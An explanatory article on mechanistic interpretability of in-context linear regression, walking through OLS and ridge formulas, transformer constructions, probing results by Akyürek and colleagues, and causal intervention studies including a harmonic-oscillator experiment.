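# Closed-form linear solutions as targets for interpreting neural networks

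## What a closed-form regression solution is and why researchers look for one inside networks

Linear regression predicts a number from other numbers by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. An estate agent might predict the price of a flat from its floor area and age, with one weight for each. For d inputs, the prediction is wᵀx = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d, and the task is to find good weights w from n examples with known outputs. Each example's inputs form a row of a matrix X, and the outputs form a vector y.

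Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors, ‖y − Xw‖². As a function of w this sum is bowl-shaped, so its lowest point lies where its gradient is zero: −2Xᵀ(y − Xw) = 0. Rearranging gives XᵀXw = Xᵀy, and if XᵀX has an inverse,

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

A closed-form solution to linear regression gives the answer with a fixed formula, without repeatedly improving a guess. The formula uses the data only through two summaries, the moment matrix XᵀX and the moment vector Xᵀy.

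When there are fewer examples than weights, XᵀX has no inverse and many weight vectors fit the data exactly. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit a single example with inputs (1, 1) and output 2. OLS then means the weight vector with the smallest norm among those that fit, here (1, 1).

Ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced in 1970, adds a penalty on large weights and minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖². The same calculation gives

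w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. For any λ above zero the inverse exists, and as λ shrinks to zero the ridge weights approach the OLS weights.

Both formulas can be worked by hand on three examples with a single input, x = (1, 2, 3) and y = (2, 3, 5). The model is a line through the origin, so it has one weight and no intercept. The moment matrix is the single number 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, and the moment vector is 2 + 6 + 15 = 23. OLS gives a weight of 23/14 ≈ 1.643, and ridge with λ = 1 gives 23/(14 + 1) ≈ 1.533. For a new input of 4, OLS predicts 6.571 and ridge predicts 6.133.

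The ridge weight is the OLS weight times 14/15. With several inputs, ridge shrinks the weights more in some directions than in others. According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), it multiplies the OLS weights along each principal direction of the data by s²/(s² + λ), where s is the size of the inputs in that direction. The weights therefore shrink most in directions where the examples carry little information.

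### Ridge regression as the best predictor

Ridge fits the three points worse than OLS does, with a squared error of 0.382 against 0.214, but there is a probabilistic reason to prefer it. Suppose each weight in a regression problem comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and each output includes Gaussian noise with variance σ². The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest average error over such problems.

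Under squared error the best guess for any uncertain quantity is its mean, so the best prediction is the average of y given the new input and the examples. Since y is linear in w, that requires only the average of w given the examples. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the data under w by the prior probability of w. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

−log p(w | X, y) = ‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) + ‖w‖²/(2τ²) + constant.

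Multiplying through by 2σ² leaves ‖y − Xw‖² + (σ²/τ²)‖w‖², which is the ridge objective with λ = σ²/τ². Completing the square rewrites it as

(w − ŵ)ᵀ(XᵀX + λI)(w − ŵ) + constant,

where ŵ is the ridge solution. An expression of that form describes a Gaussian centred on ŵ, and the mean of a Gaussian sits at its peak. The Bayes-optimal prediction is therefore ŵᵀx, with λ equal to the noise variance over the prior variance of the weights.

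In the three-point example, λ = 1 is the right choice if the noise and the weights have equal variance. If the noise variance were four times the weight variance, the best weight would be 23/18 = 1.278. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) derives OLS, the λ = 0 case, as the most probable answer under a uniform prior, which makes all weights equally likely. The solution also approaches OLS as the noise variance shrinks to zero, because λ then goes to zero.

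Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, use a more general version, in which the weights may have any mean μ and covariance Σ:

ŵ = (XᵀX/σ² + Σ⁻¹)⁻¹(Xᵀy/σ² + Σ⁻¹μ).

Setting μ = 0 and Σ = τ²I gives ordinary ridge regression. They call this estimator their "gold standard" and count a network as successful at the regression task when its error nearly matches the estimator's.

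The derivation matters because networks are usually trained to minimise average squared error over random problems. If those problems have Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, the ridge formula achieves the lowest possible loss, so researchers know before training what a perfectly trained network would output.

### Regression inside a prompt

Most of the experiments use a task that Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, set for transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The network receives a prompt of the form

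x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, x_k, y_k, x_query

and must output the y that belongs to x_query. Every prompt has its own regression weights, and the network has to infer them from the pairs. Its own parameters stay fixed throughout. This is in-context regression. The three-point example would read 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 4, and a network that behaved like OLS would answer 6.571.

Garg and colleagues used inputs with 20 components and drew both the inputs and the regression weights from a standard Gaussian. They added no noise in training. Each y is a single number, so they padded it with zeros to the length of x, then passed every item through a learned linear map into the network. The model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters. It made a prediction after every x in the sequence, and training minimized the combined squared error of these predictions over 500,000 steps, each with 64 new prompts. Other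 researchers put each x and its y together in one position and use a zero for the unknown y.

Garg and colleagues measured the transformer's squared error on new prompts, using a scale where always answering zero scores 1. With 20 examples, enough to determine the 20 weights exactly, OLS makes no error and the transformer scored 0.02, which fell to 0.0006 with 40 examples. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because training used 32 million weight vectors, and picking the best of them for each new prompt would still leave an error of about 0.2.

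The result showed that a transformer can do regression about as well as the formula, but not how it does so. As *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) points out, OLS itself fits the description of an in-context learner, because it takes in examples and a query and returns a prediction. A statistician wrote down the procedure for OLS, whereas the transformer learned whatever procedure it uses during training and stores it somewhere in millions of parameters.

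### The parts of a transformer

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called activations, for each position in the prompt and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention moves information between positions. Each position produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector, all linear functions of its activations. The inner product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The position that produced the query then receives the weighted average of the value vectors. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. In models like those Garg and colleagues trained, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

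Several of the theoretical results concern linear self-attention, which leaves out the softmax, so that each layer only multiplies and adds.

After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network both add their results to the vector already at that position, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A number that an early layer writes there remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it, so it makes sense to look for an intermediate result at a particular layer and position.

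Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of an activation vector from each entry and divides by the standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). Engineers include it to keep training stable, but a network can also use the division to compute a least-squares ratio.

### The appeal of a known formula

For any regression prompt, researchers can calculate the correct answer to any precision, along with each intermediate quantity that an algorithm must compute to reach it. For the ridge formula, these quantities are the moment vector, the moment matrix, the inverse of that matrix after λI is added, and the final weights. Researchers have no such agreed list of things to look for when they study how a language model answers a question about history.

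Rival algorithms also leave different traces. All of the following arrive at the ridge weight of 1.533 in the three-point example:

- Direct use of the formula produces 14 and 23, then 1/15, then 23/15.
- Taking in one example at a time, and updating the inverse after each, produces the inverses 1/2, 1/6 and 1/15. The corresponding weights are 1, 1.333 and 1.533.
- Gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it downhill, can go through the weights 1.150, 1.438 and 1.509 and get as close to 1.533 as its number of steps allows. It never computes an inverse.

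A Newton iteration would instead compute a series of approximations to 1/15. A researcher who could read these numbers out of a network would have evidence about which algorithm it uses. In larger problems, the algorithms' intermediate values differ more because the inverse is a matrix rather than a single number.

### The obstacles

Attention is well suited to computing the moment vector in the ridge formula, which is a sum over examples of x times y, because linear attention computes sums of products over positions. The formula also needs an inverse, which in one dimension means a division. The softmax divides only by the sum of its own exponentials. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, says most accounts of in-context regression have settled on gradient descent because it replaces the division with repeated multiplication and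 addition.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer layer can move, multiply and divide numbers held in its activations. Their method for multiplication, given in the appendix, relies on the curvature of the feed-forward network's nonlinear function near zero, which yields an approximate product when the inputs are small. Their separate proof for division uses layer normalisation.

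Space is a further constraint. Their construction for the ridge formula needs on the order of d² activations because it must store a matrix, while one step of gradient descent needs only on the order of d. In Garg and colleagues' task, the moment matrix has 210 distinct entries, and their model has 256 numbers per position for all its computation. The matrix would barely fit in one position, though the network could spread it over several positions or compress it.

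The other obstacle is that a network's outputs are weak evidence of its method. The one-at-a-time updates in the list above produce exactly the same weight as the direct formula, and ten steps of gradient descent come too close to it for a test of ordinary precision to detect the difference. Ridge weights have a second closed form, Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, which compares the examples with one another and never forms the moment matrix. A network that used this version would compute a closed-form solution without one of the intermediates on the list.

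### Four claims to keep apart

The claim that a transformer can do ridge regression is easily confused with the claim that a particular transformer does it. Four separate claims are involved: that the network can represent the solution, that its outputs match the solution's predictions, that its activations contain the intermediate quantities used to calculate the solution, and that the network uses those quantities.

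To show that a network can represent an algorithm, researchers use a construction, in which they choose the parameters by hand and prove that the resulting network runs the algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues did this for a step of gradient descent and for a ridge update on a single example, and noted that stacking layers extends the result to many examples. They described their results as bounds on what suffices to implement an algorithm, "though not necessarily learn" it. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, still considered it unclear whether training produces the published constructions. It is most informative to find that no setting of the parameters can run an algorithm, because then a trained network of that size cannot be running it either.

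Matching outputs are the easiest evidence to collect and to overrate. Training on Gaussian problems drives any sufficiently capable network towards the ridge predictions, whatever happens inside it, so a close match on such problems mainly confirms that training worked. The comparison is more informative when the candidate algorithms give different answers, so Akyürek and colleagues looked at prompts with fewer examples than weights, where reasonable learning rules differ.

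To find out whether a network's activations contain an intermediate quantity, such as the moment vector, researchers freeze the network and train a probe, a small model that predicts the quantity from the activations. Low error on prompts the probe has not seen means the information is present. But the raw examples already determine the moment vector, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute it from a layer that merely stores x and y. The evidence is therefore stronger if the probe is simple and does worse on the input layer or on a network whose task doesn't require the quantity. Even then, the quantity may be a by-product that later layers don't use.

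It is hardest to show that a network uses a quantity, and none of Akyürek and colleagues' three kinds of evidence was designed to show this. Doing so requires an intervention, in which researchers change an activation or a parameter and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Suppose that a network given the three-point example appears to hold the moment vector, 23, at some layer. If it applies the ridge formula with λ = 1 to that number, then overwriting 23 with 30 should move the weight from 1.533 to 2, and the prediction for an input of 4 from 6.133 to 8. A shift to 8 would be strong evidence because the hypothesis predicted that exact value. A shift to another value would suggest that the number affects the output in a different way. No shift would be harder to interpret, because the network might not use the 23, or it might hold a second copy that the researcher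 left unchanged.

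## A transformer trained on regression examples: predictions and decoded quantities

Much of the later search followed the approach of Akyürek and colleagues, a group at Google, MIT and Stanford. They proved that a transformer can carry out single steps of gradient descent and of ridge regression, compared a trained transformer's predictions with those of textbook methods, and trained probes on its activations. They used the task Garg and colleagues introduced, mostly with eight inputs instead of twenty.

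### Building a ridge update from four operations

The construction treats a transformer's activations as a table, with a column for each position in the prompt and a row for each entry of the activation vector. Four operations act on this table:

- Move copies a block of entries from one position to the same position or a later one.
- Multiply treats two blocks in a column as matrices and writes their product into a third block.
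- Divide divides a block by the absolute value of a single entry.
- The affine map multiplies two blocks by fixed matrices, then adds the results and a constant.

A single transformer layer with suitable parameters can perform any one of them. Attention does the copying, and position embeddings, fixed vectors that mark each item's place in the prompt, let a head put nearly all its weight on one chosen position.

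Multiplication happens in the feed-forward network, which applies a nonlinear function called GeLU. Near zero, GeLU is close to a straight line plus a parabola. The straight-line parts cancel in the expression

√(π/2) · [GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b)] ≈ ab,

and the parabolas leave the product, because (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. The approximation is good only for small numbers, so the network has to scale its inputs down and the result back up. To multiply 2 by 3, it can use 0.02 and 0.03, obtain 0.00059956, and multiply by 10,000 to get 5.996.

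Division uses the standard deviation in layer normalisation. Suppose an activation vector holds a very large multiple of the divisor c, a negative entry of nearly the same magnitude, and a small number y. The two large entries almost entirely determine the standard deviation, so normalising the vector turns y into a known multiple of y/|c|.

One gradient step on a single example takes nine of these operations and no division. The ridge formula requires the inverse of a matrix, whereas the division trick handles only one divisor at a time. Akyürek and colleagues closed this gap with the Sherman–Morrison formula of 1950, which updates a known inverse after a small change to the matrix:

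(A + uvᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹u vᵀA⁻¹) / (1 + vᵀA⁻¹u).

The denominator is a single number. The matrix in the ridge formula, XᵀX + λI, equals λI plus a term xxᵀ for each example. A procedure can start with the inverse of λI, which is I/λ, set u and v to the first example's inputs, compute the new inverse, and repeat for each remaining example.

For λ = 1 and an example with inputs (1, 2) and output 3, the starting inverse is the identity matrix and the denominator is 1 + 5 = 6. The updated inverse has rows (5/6, −1/3) and (−1/3, 1/3). Multiplying it by xy = (3, 6) gives the weights (0.5, 1), the ridge solution for that example. If the next example has inputs (1, 0), the denominator becomes 11/6 and the inverse has rows (5/11, −2/11) and (−2/11, 3/11). Inverting the full matrix for both examples gives the same result.

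### One update per theorem

The theorem itself covers only one update. It states that a constant number of layers and on the order of d² activations are enough to predict with

w′ = (λI + xxᵀ)⁻¹xy,

the ridge solution for a single example. The appendix lists 14 operations for this, including one division. With only one example the expression simplifies to xy/(λ + ‖x‖²), which involves no matrix at all, so storing the d × d inverse becomes worthwhile only when a second example arrives.

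Each additional example needs another group of layers, so the required depth grows at least in proportion to the number of examples. Akyürek and colleagues' main trained network had 16 layers. With eight inputs, determining the weights takes eight examples, which leaves two layers per update. The trained network therefore cannot be running the construction as written, even though some of the 14 operations could run in parallel.

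Later constructions covered whole prompts with fewer layers. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can approximate ridge regression over all the examples, and that for least squares it needs only logarithmically many layers. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) describes a transformer that approximates the ridge solution at every position in the prompt at once, using an attention layer to approximate each gradient step. These results are good support for the claim that transformers can closely approximate ridge regression. The second construction, however, is iterative and never computes the inverse in the formula.

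### Measuring how closely two predictors agree

Akyürek and colleagues trained networks on prompts of 40 example pairs, with inputs and regression weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. They searched over depth, hidden size (the number of activations per position) and number of attention heads. The best network for the main experiments had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and 4 heads.

They compared this network with other predictors in two ways. The squared prediction difference gives two predictors the same examples and the same new input, squares the difference between their answers, and averages over many random prompts:

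SPD = E[(prediction 1 − prediction 2)²].

The difference measures how far apart two methods' predictions are, not how far either is from the true output, so it can be zero even when both methods are wrong.

The implicit linear weight difference compares weights instead. OLS and ridge have weight vectors, but a transformer only returns predictions. So the researchers hold the examples fixed, collect the transformer's predictions for many new inputs, and fit a linear model to those predictions. The fitted weights are the ones the transformer appears to be using. The measure is the squared distance between these weights and the other method's weights, averaged over prompts.

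In the three-point example from the introduction, the OLS and ridge weights are 1.643 and 1.533, so the squared weight difference is 0.012. The squared prediction difference, averaged over new inputs from a standard Gaussian, is also 0.012. The two measures are always equal for linear predictors with such inputs, because the average of ((w₁ − w₂)ᵀx)² is ‖w₁ − w₂‖². They can differ for a transformer only if its predictions are not linear in the new input.

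### Matching least squares on noiseless data

On data without noise, the transformer's predictions were closest to those of OLS. The squared difference between the two, divided by the number of inputs, was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples, on a scale where the outputs have a variance of 1. The transformer's predictions were further from those of ridge regression with λ = 0.1, a single gradient step on all the examples, one pass of gradient descent through the examples in turn, and averages over the three nearest examples.

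The comparison is most useful with fewer than eight examples, which are too few to determine the weights. OLS then uses the smallest weight vector that fits the examples, and the transformer's predictions still consistently matched those of OLS.

The network's predictions match OLS because OLS is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the noiseless Gaussian problems it was trained on. The match rules out the nearest-neighbour averages and the crude gradient methods as descriptions of the network's behaviour, but any accurate least-squares solver would pass the same test.

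The transformer also departed slightly from the formula. For fixed examples, an OLS prediction is exactly linear in the new input. Akyürek and colleagues fitted a linear function to the transformer's predictions and found that the fit was imperfect with few examples and improved with more. They concluded that the network's predictor is "not purely linear". Part of this effect may come from their use of R², which measures deviations from the linear fit relative to the total variation in the predictions. With one example and eight inputs, OLS predictions vary only an eighth as much as the true outputs, so a deviation of a given size lowers R² far more than it would with eight examples.

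### The ridge penalty changes with the noise

Akyürek and colleagues then added noise to the outputs and varied the noise variance σ² and the variance τ² of the regression weights. For each setting, the Bayes-optimal predictor is ridge regression with penalty λ = σ²/τ². They measured the transformer's distance from OLS and from ridge with four different penalties, averaging over prompts with too few examples to determine the weights.

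The table gives the squared prediction differences that Akyürek and colleagues reported, per input and in units of 0.00001. Each column is a training setting, and the predictor with the smallest number in a column is the closest to the transformer in that setting.

| Predictor | σ²/τ² = 0 | 1/16 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 4/9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | **1.25** | 13.4 | 39.6 | 151 | 413 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/16 | 11.0 | **3.29** | 11.2 | 82.4 | 292 |
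| Ridge, λ = 1/9 | 34.9 | 9.65 | **3.86** | 45.0 | 215 |
| Ridge, λ = 1/4 | 169 | 86.4 | 43.9 | **3.30** | 68.1 |
| Ridge, λ = 4/9 | 483 | 309 | 221 | 75.2 | **6.10** |

In every column, the predictor with the Bayes-optimal penalty is closest, and the next closest is about 3 to 14 times as far away. This shows that the network's predictions shrink by roughly the right amount as the data become noisier, but the experiment compared only five penalties, so it does not determine the best-fitting λ precisely.

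This is stronger evidence than the match to OLS, because the theory predicted five different answers and all five were correct. But it is evidence only about outputs, and gradient descent run to convergence on the ridge objective would produce the same pattern. The prompts also came from the training distribution, and in some later experiments with shifted inputs, predictions no longer closely matched least squares.

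### Smaller networks match different methods

The main network was probably too large for its size to limit which algorithm it could learn. Akyürek and colleagues therefore trained networks of different depths, choosing the best hidden size and number of heads at each depth. They used noiseless data, for which OLS is the best possible predictor.

One-layer networks were closest to one step of gradient descent, those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched OLS. Akyürek and colleagues called these changes "algorithmic phase transitions". Each phase is named after the nearest method on a short list, but that method could still be far from the network. For example, Akyürek and colleagues noted that a gradient step did not approximate the one-layer network well in absolute terms.

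The choice of learning rate, α, may account for some of the poor fit. One gradient step from zero on all the examples gives the weights 2αXᵀy. For eight Gaussian inputs and n noiseless examples, the average error is smallest when 2α = 1/(n + 9). The best α is therefore between 0.031 and 0.05 for one to seven examples, but the comparison used 0.01 and 0.02. A network that had learned a gradient step with a well-chosen α would have differed from both.

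*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) later supported the one-layer result by proving that a single layer of linear attention reaches its lowest training loss when it performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient. The networks in the depth experiment were more complex, with softmax attention, feed-forward layers and layer normalisation. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) described it as still unclear whether conclusions about simplified networks apply to standard transformers trained from start to finish.

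Gradient descent stopped after a few steps could explain the ridge phase without any ridge formula. Along a principal direction in which the inputs have size s, ridge multiplies the OLS weights by s²/(s² + λ), and stopping gradient descent after k steps of size η multiplies them by 1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵏ. Both methods shrink the weights most in directions where the inputs are small. With s² = 1, ridge with λ = 1 keeps 50% of the OLS weight and three gradient steps of size 0.2 keep 49%. With s² = 4, they keep 80% and 99%, so the methods are not identical, but a network limited to a few steps could easily be nearer to ridge than to OLS or to a single gradient step.

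Hidden size provides evidence that trained networks do not use the published construction. Networks came close to ridge-like solutions with 16 activations per position for problems with 8 inputs, and with 32 for problems with 16 inputs. The moment matrices for those problems have 36 and 136 distinct entries, too many to fit in the activations at one position. Akyürek and colleagues took this as a sign that trained networks use space more efficiently than the construction does. The networks might compress the matrix, spread it across positions, or use a method that never stores it.

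They also searched, for problems with 1 to 20 inputs, for the smallest networks whose predictions were closer to OLS than to ridge with λ = 0.1. One attention head was enough in every case. The required depth and hidden size rose in steps as the number of inputs increased, but no problem needed more than 8 layers or 32 activations when the other settings were free to vary. An algorithm that takes in one example per layer would need 20 layers for the 20 examples that determine 20 weights. The smallest networks' predictions may still have been far from OLS, because the criterion only required them to be closer to OLS than to ridge.

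### Probing for the moment vector and the weights

Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on regression problems with four inputs, froze it, and tried to decode the moment vector Xᵀy and the OLS weights from each layer. They calculated both targets from the first n examples in the prompt and trained separate probes for different values of n.

Each probe learns one weight for each position in the prompt and uses the same weights for all prompts. It applies a linear map to the activations and averages the results over positions using those weights. It then predicts the target from this average, with either another linear map or a two-layer network of 512 hidden units. The position weights show where the probe finds the information, and comparing the linear and nonlinear versions shows whether a linear map is enough to extract it.

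Probes could not accurately recover the moment vector or the OLS weights from the input layer. The moment vector became decodable at about layer 7 and the OLS weights at about layer 12. This order is consistent with a calculation that first sums the products of inputs and outputs and then solves for the weights.

The probes for the first n examples put most of their position weight on the nth output, the earliest position where all n pairs are available. But with four or more examples, they spread it evenly over the output positions from the fourth onwards. This is expected for the OLS weights, since four noiseless examples determine all four weights and later examples don't change them.

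For both targets, the nonlinear probe did better than the linear one. In the construction, a quantity such as Xᵀy occupies its own block of activations, so a linear probe could decode it perfectly. The trained network evidently stores the information differently. It is also less certain what the network has computed, because a nonlinear probe can do some of the calculation itself.

The probe averages over positions before it applies any nonlinear function, so given only the raw inputs of two or more examples, it cannot multiply each x by its own y and add the products. Its failure at the input layer is therefore partly a consequence of its design. Its success at layer 7 is more informative, because it means the network had already brought the examples together in some form. But the network may not have computed Xᵀy by then. The forty pairs, with four inputs and one output each, contain 200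 numbers, and a position with 512 activations could hold copies of them all for the probe to combine.

To check that the probes were not succeeding trivially, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on problems in which every regression weight was always 1. They then gave it prompts with random Gaussian weights and trained probes on its activations. These probes had much higher error. A network thus acquires the information about Xᵀy when it has to learn from examples, and ordinary mixing by attention does not produce it to the same degree.

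The control transformer could solve its own task by adding up the inputs at the current position, so it did not need to store earlier outputs or even attend to them. A low error in the main network and a high error in the control could therefore mean that the main network computes the moment vector, or only that it gathers the examples it needs. A control task that requires a network to store all the pairs, but not to do regression on them, would better distinguish these possibilities.

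### Why the moment vector does not identify the algorithm

Even if the network does compute Xᵀy, both of the main candidate algorithms need it. The ridge formula multiplies it by an inverse, and gradient descent on all the examples uses it at every step:

w ← w − 2α(XᵀXw + λw − Xᵀy).

If the starting weights are zero, the first gradient step is 2αXᵀy. Garg and colleagues had used nearly the same estimate, the average of xy over the examples, as a baseline. In the three-point example, the closed-form solution divides 23 by 15, while a first gradient step with α = 0.025 multiplies 23 by 0.05. A probe that found 23 would be equally consistent with both.

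The decoded vector does give weak evidence against the hypothesis that the transformer runs a single pass of gradient descent, one example at a time, because such a pass uses each product xy in turn and does not require their sum.

Finding the OLS weights at layer 12 doesn't distinguish between the main candidate algorithms, since every successful algorithm ends with those weights or with something very close. Intermediate quantities would distinguish them, because the ridge formula uses an inverse matrix and gradient descent produces partly converged weights in successive layers. Akyürek and colleagues did not probe for either. Their abstract mentions "moment matrices", but the probing experiment targeted the vector Xᵀy, and they reported no probe for XᵀX.

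They also did not test whether the network uses the quantities the probes decoded. Testing this by intervention would be difficult because the moment vector is encoded nonlinearly, so there is no fixed direction in the activations along which to change it. Later researchers intervened on decoded quantities in other transformers trained on linear regression.

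## Testing whether a decoded quantity is used: linear regression and the harmonic oscillator

Akyürek and colleagues decoded the moment vector and the OLS weights from their transformer, but they did not test whether the network used either. Belinkov had already reviewed the shortcomings of probing in language model research in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), and three of those shortcomings matter most for regression.

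*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a large probe may do the calculation itself. A control network like the one Akyürek and colleagues trained can guard against this, and so can comparing positions in the prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) reports that probes could decode the first difference of a number sequence at one position in the prompt, but at a later one they did worse than a constant guess.

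The decoded quantity may also be correlated with the one the network uses. If every prompt had the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the OLS weight would always be the moment vector divided by 14, and any probe that could decode one could decode the other.

Finally, the decoded quantity may be a by-product. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) found a clear case in transformers trained to give a chosen digit of a number N written in base B. The digit in position D has the closed form ⌊N/Bᴰ⌋ mod B. For the tens digit of 345, this means dividing by 10, dropping the fraction to get 34, and taking the remainder after dividing by 10 again, which is 4. The networks answered 99.83% of new problems correctly. Linear probes decoded N/Bᴰ from the position that holds D with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

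Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the D position with the corresponding values from another prompt. If those values carried N/Bᴰ, taking them from a prompt with a different N or a different B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When only D differed, the network gave the other prompt's answer 99.84% of the time. The D position therefore contained the quotient but passed on only D. Probes could decode much of the quotient even from untrained networks with random parameters. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine N, B and D, so those positions might still compute the closed form.

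A failed probe also doesn't prove that a network isn't using a quantity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a vision transformer that counts objects. Probes decoded the count poorly from the middle layers, but copying one object's activations in those layers from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes decoded the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect.

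### Four criteria from a regression with one weight

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, proposed explicit criteria for deciding whether a transformer uses a particular method. They developed the criteria on noiseless linear regression with a single weight, y = wx. The data consisted of 5,000 series of 65 examples. Each series had its own w, and both w and x lay between −0.75 and 0.75. They trained 25 transformers, each with one to five layers, 2 to 32 activations per position, a single attention head and no layer normalisation.

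Even on this task, a network need not compute the weight w. Given the pair (2, 3) and a new input of 4, it can divide 3 by 2 to get w = 1.5, then multiply by 4 to get 6. It can also get 6 without computing w, by dividing 4 by 2 and multiplying by 3.

Kantamneni and colleagues' criteria for the use of a method are:

1. The activations encode the method's intermediate.
2. Networks predict better when they encode the intermediate better.
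3. The intermediate accounts for almost all the variance of some activation vector.
4. Changing the intermediate in the activations changes the output as the method predicts.

They regarded encoding and its link with performance as correlational evidence, explained variance as weak causal evidence, and successful intervention as strong causal evidence.

To measure encoding, they trained linear probes and what they called Taylor probes, which test whether some combination of w, w² and higher powers is a linear function of the activations. Most of the larger networks encoded w linearly, while smaller ones often did not encode it at all, with a sharp boundary between the two groups. Three networks showed signs of encoding w², and powers above w² added little.

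Networks with lower error generally encoded w better. In the best networks, predictions and the encoding improved together as the number of examples increased. Size may explain part of the difference between networks, because a larger network has more capacity for the task and also gives the probe more activations.

For the variance criterion, Kantamneni and colleagues reversed the probe and predicted the activations from w and w², which often explained much of the variance in an activation vector. They reasoned that a network would be unlikely to encode a number this strongly if it did not use it.

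The researchers also used the reverse probe to intervene on the networks. Whatever the true weight in the prompt, they set the activations to the values that the reverse probe gives for w = 0.5, then divided the network's prediction by the input to find the weight it was applying. The intervention worked in 4 of the 25 networks, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. In networks that encoded w², the resulting weights included both 0.5 and −0.5. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because a network that stored only w² would have no information about the sign of w.

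The networks in the 16 failed cases might still use w. They might hold a second copy of it, or the reconstructed activations might lack other information that later layers need. Kantamneni and colleagues stated the intervention criterion as an "if and only if" condition, which is too strong because a network could use w and still fail the test for either reason.

The four successes show that those networks use the weight, but not how they compute it. Without noise, a network could compute the weight by dividing a single y by its x. Intervening on an earlier quantity, such as Σxy, could distinguish this shortcut from methods that combine all the examples.

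### Three methods for predicting an oscillator

The oscillator offers more distinctive intermediates. A mass on a spring with position x and velocity v obeys the equation

ẍ + 2γẋ + ω₀²x = 0,

where ω₀ sets how fast it oscillates and γ how quickly friction damps the motion. If z = (x, v), the equation becomes ż = Az, where A is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω₀², −2γ).

Kantamneni and colleagues trained transformers of the same 25 sizes to predict the next position and velocity from the earlier ones. Their main experiment had no damping. Every series had its own frequency and its own time step Δt, and the network had to infer what it needed from the motion. They considered three numerical methods:

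| Method | Next state | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear multistep | Σ αⱼzₙ₋ⱼ + Σ βⱼAΔt zₙ₋ⱼ | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | (I + AΔt + (AΔt)²/2! + … + (AΔt)ᵏ/k!) zₙ | (AΔt)ʲ |
| Matrix exponential | e^(AΔt) zₙ | e^(AΔt) |

The multistep method combines several past states and their rates of change, using fixed coefficients α and β. Its second sum can include the next state itself. The Taylor expansion uses only the current state and becomes the matrix exponential when it has infinitely many terms. Without damping, the matrix exponential has the rows

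(cos θ, sin θ/ω₀) and (−ω₀ sin θ, cos θ), where θ = ω₀Δt.

Suppose ω₀ = 1 and the mass starts at rest at position 1. After a time step of 1, the matrix exponential gives the exact state, (0.540, −0.841), and a Taylor expansion up to the cubic term gives (0.500, −0.833). After a time step of 3, the exact state is (−0.990, −0.141), but the expansion gives (−3.5, 1.5). The training data included steps as long as a full oscillation, so a network that relied on a short expansion would often have been badly wrong.

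The table gives Kantamneni and colleagues' scores for the undamped oscillator, with scores for an underdamped oscillator in brackets. They used (AΔt)³ as the Taylor intermediate. The encoding and variance scores are the highest among the networks.

| Measurement | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding of the intermediate (R²) | 0.66 (0.51) | 0.67 (0.25) | 0.84 (0.54) |
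| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 (0.44) | 0.74 (0.39) | 0.89 (0.44) |
| Variance of activations explained | 0.42 (0.15) | 0.53 (0.11) | 0.78 (0.16) |
| Share of networks with a successful intervention | 0.44 (none given) | 0.44 (none given) | 0.72 (none given) |

Each intervention in the table replaced a network's activations with a reconstruction from one method's intermediate. It counted as successful if the network still predicted better than a constant guess. Interventions using the matrix exponential succeeded in 18 of the 25 networks, compared with 11 for each of the other methods, and their errors were about a tenth as large.

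In a more demanding test than beating a constant guess, Kantamneni and colleagues recalculated each intermediate for a different time step and checked whether the predictions changed as if the data had that time step. They reported results for two networks, and the matrix exponential did best in both, even in the one whose activations the other two methods explained best. Changing ω₀ gave similar results.

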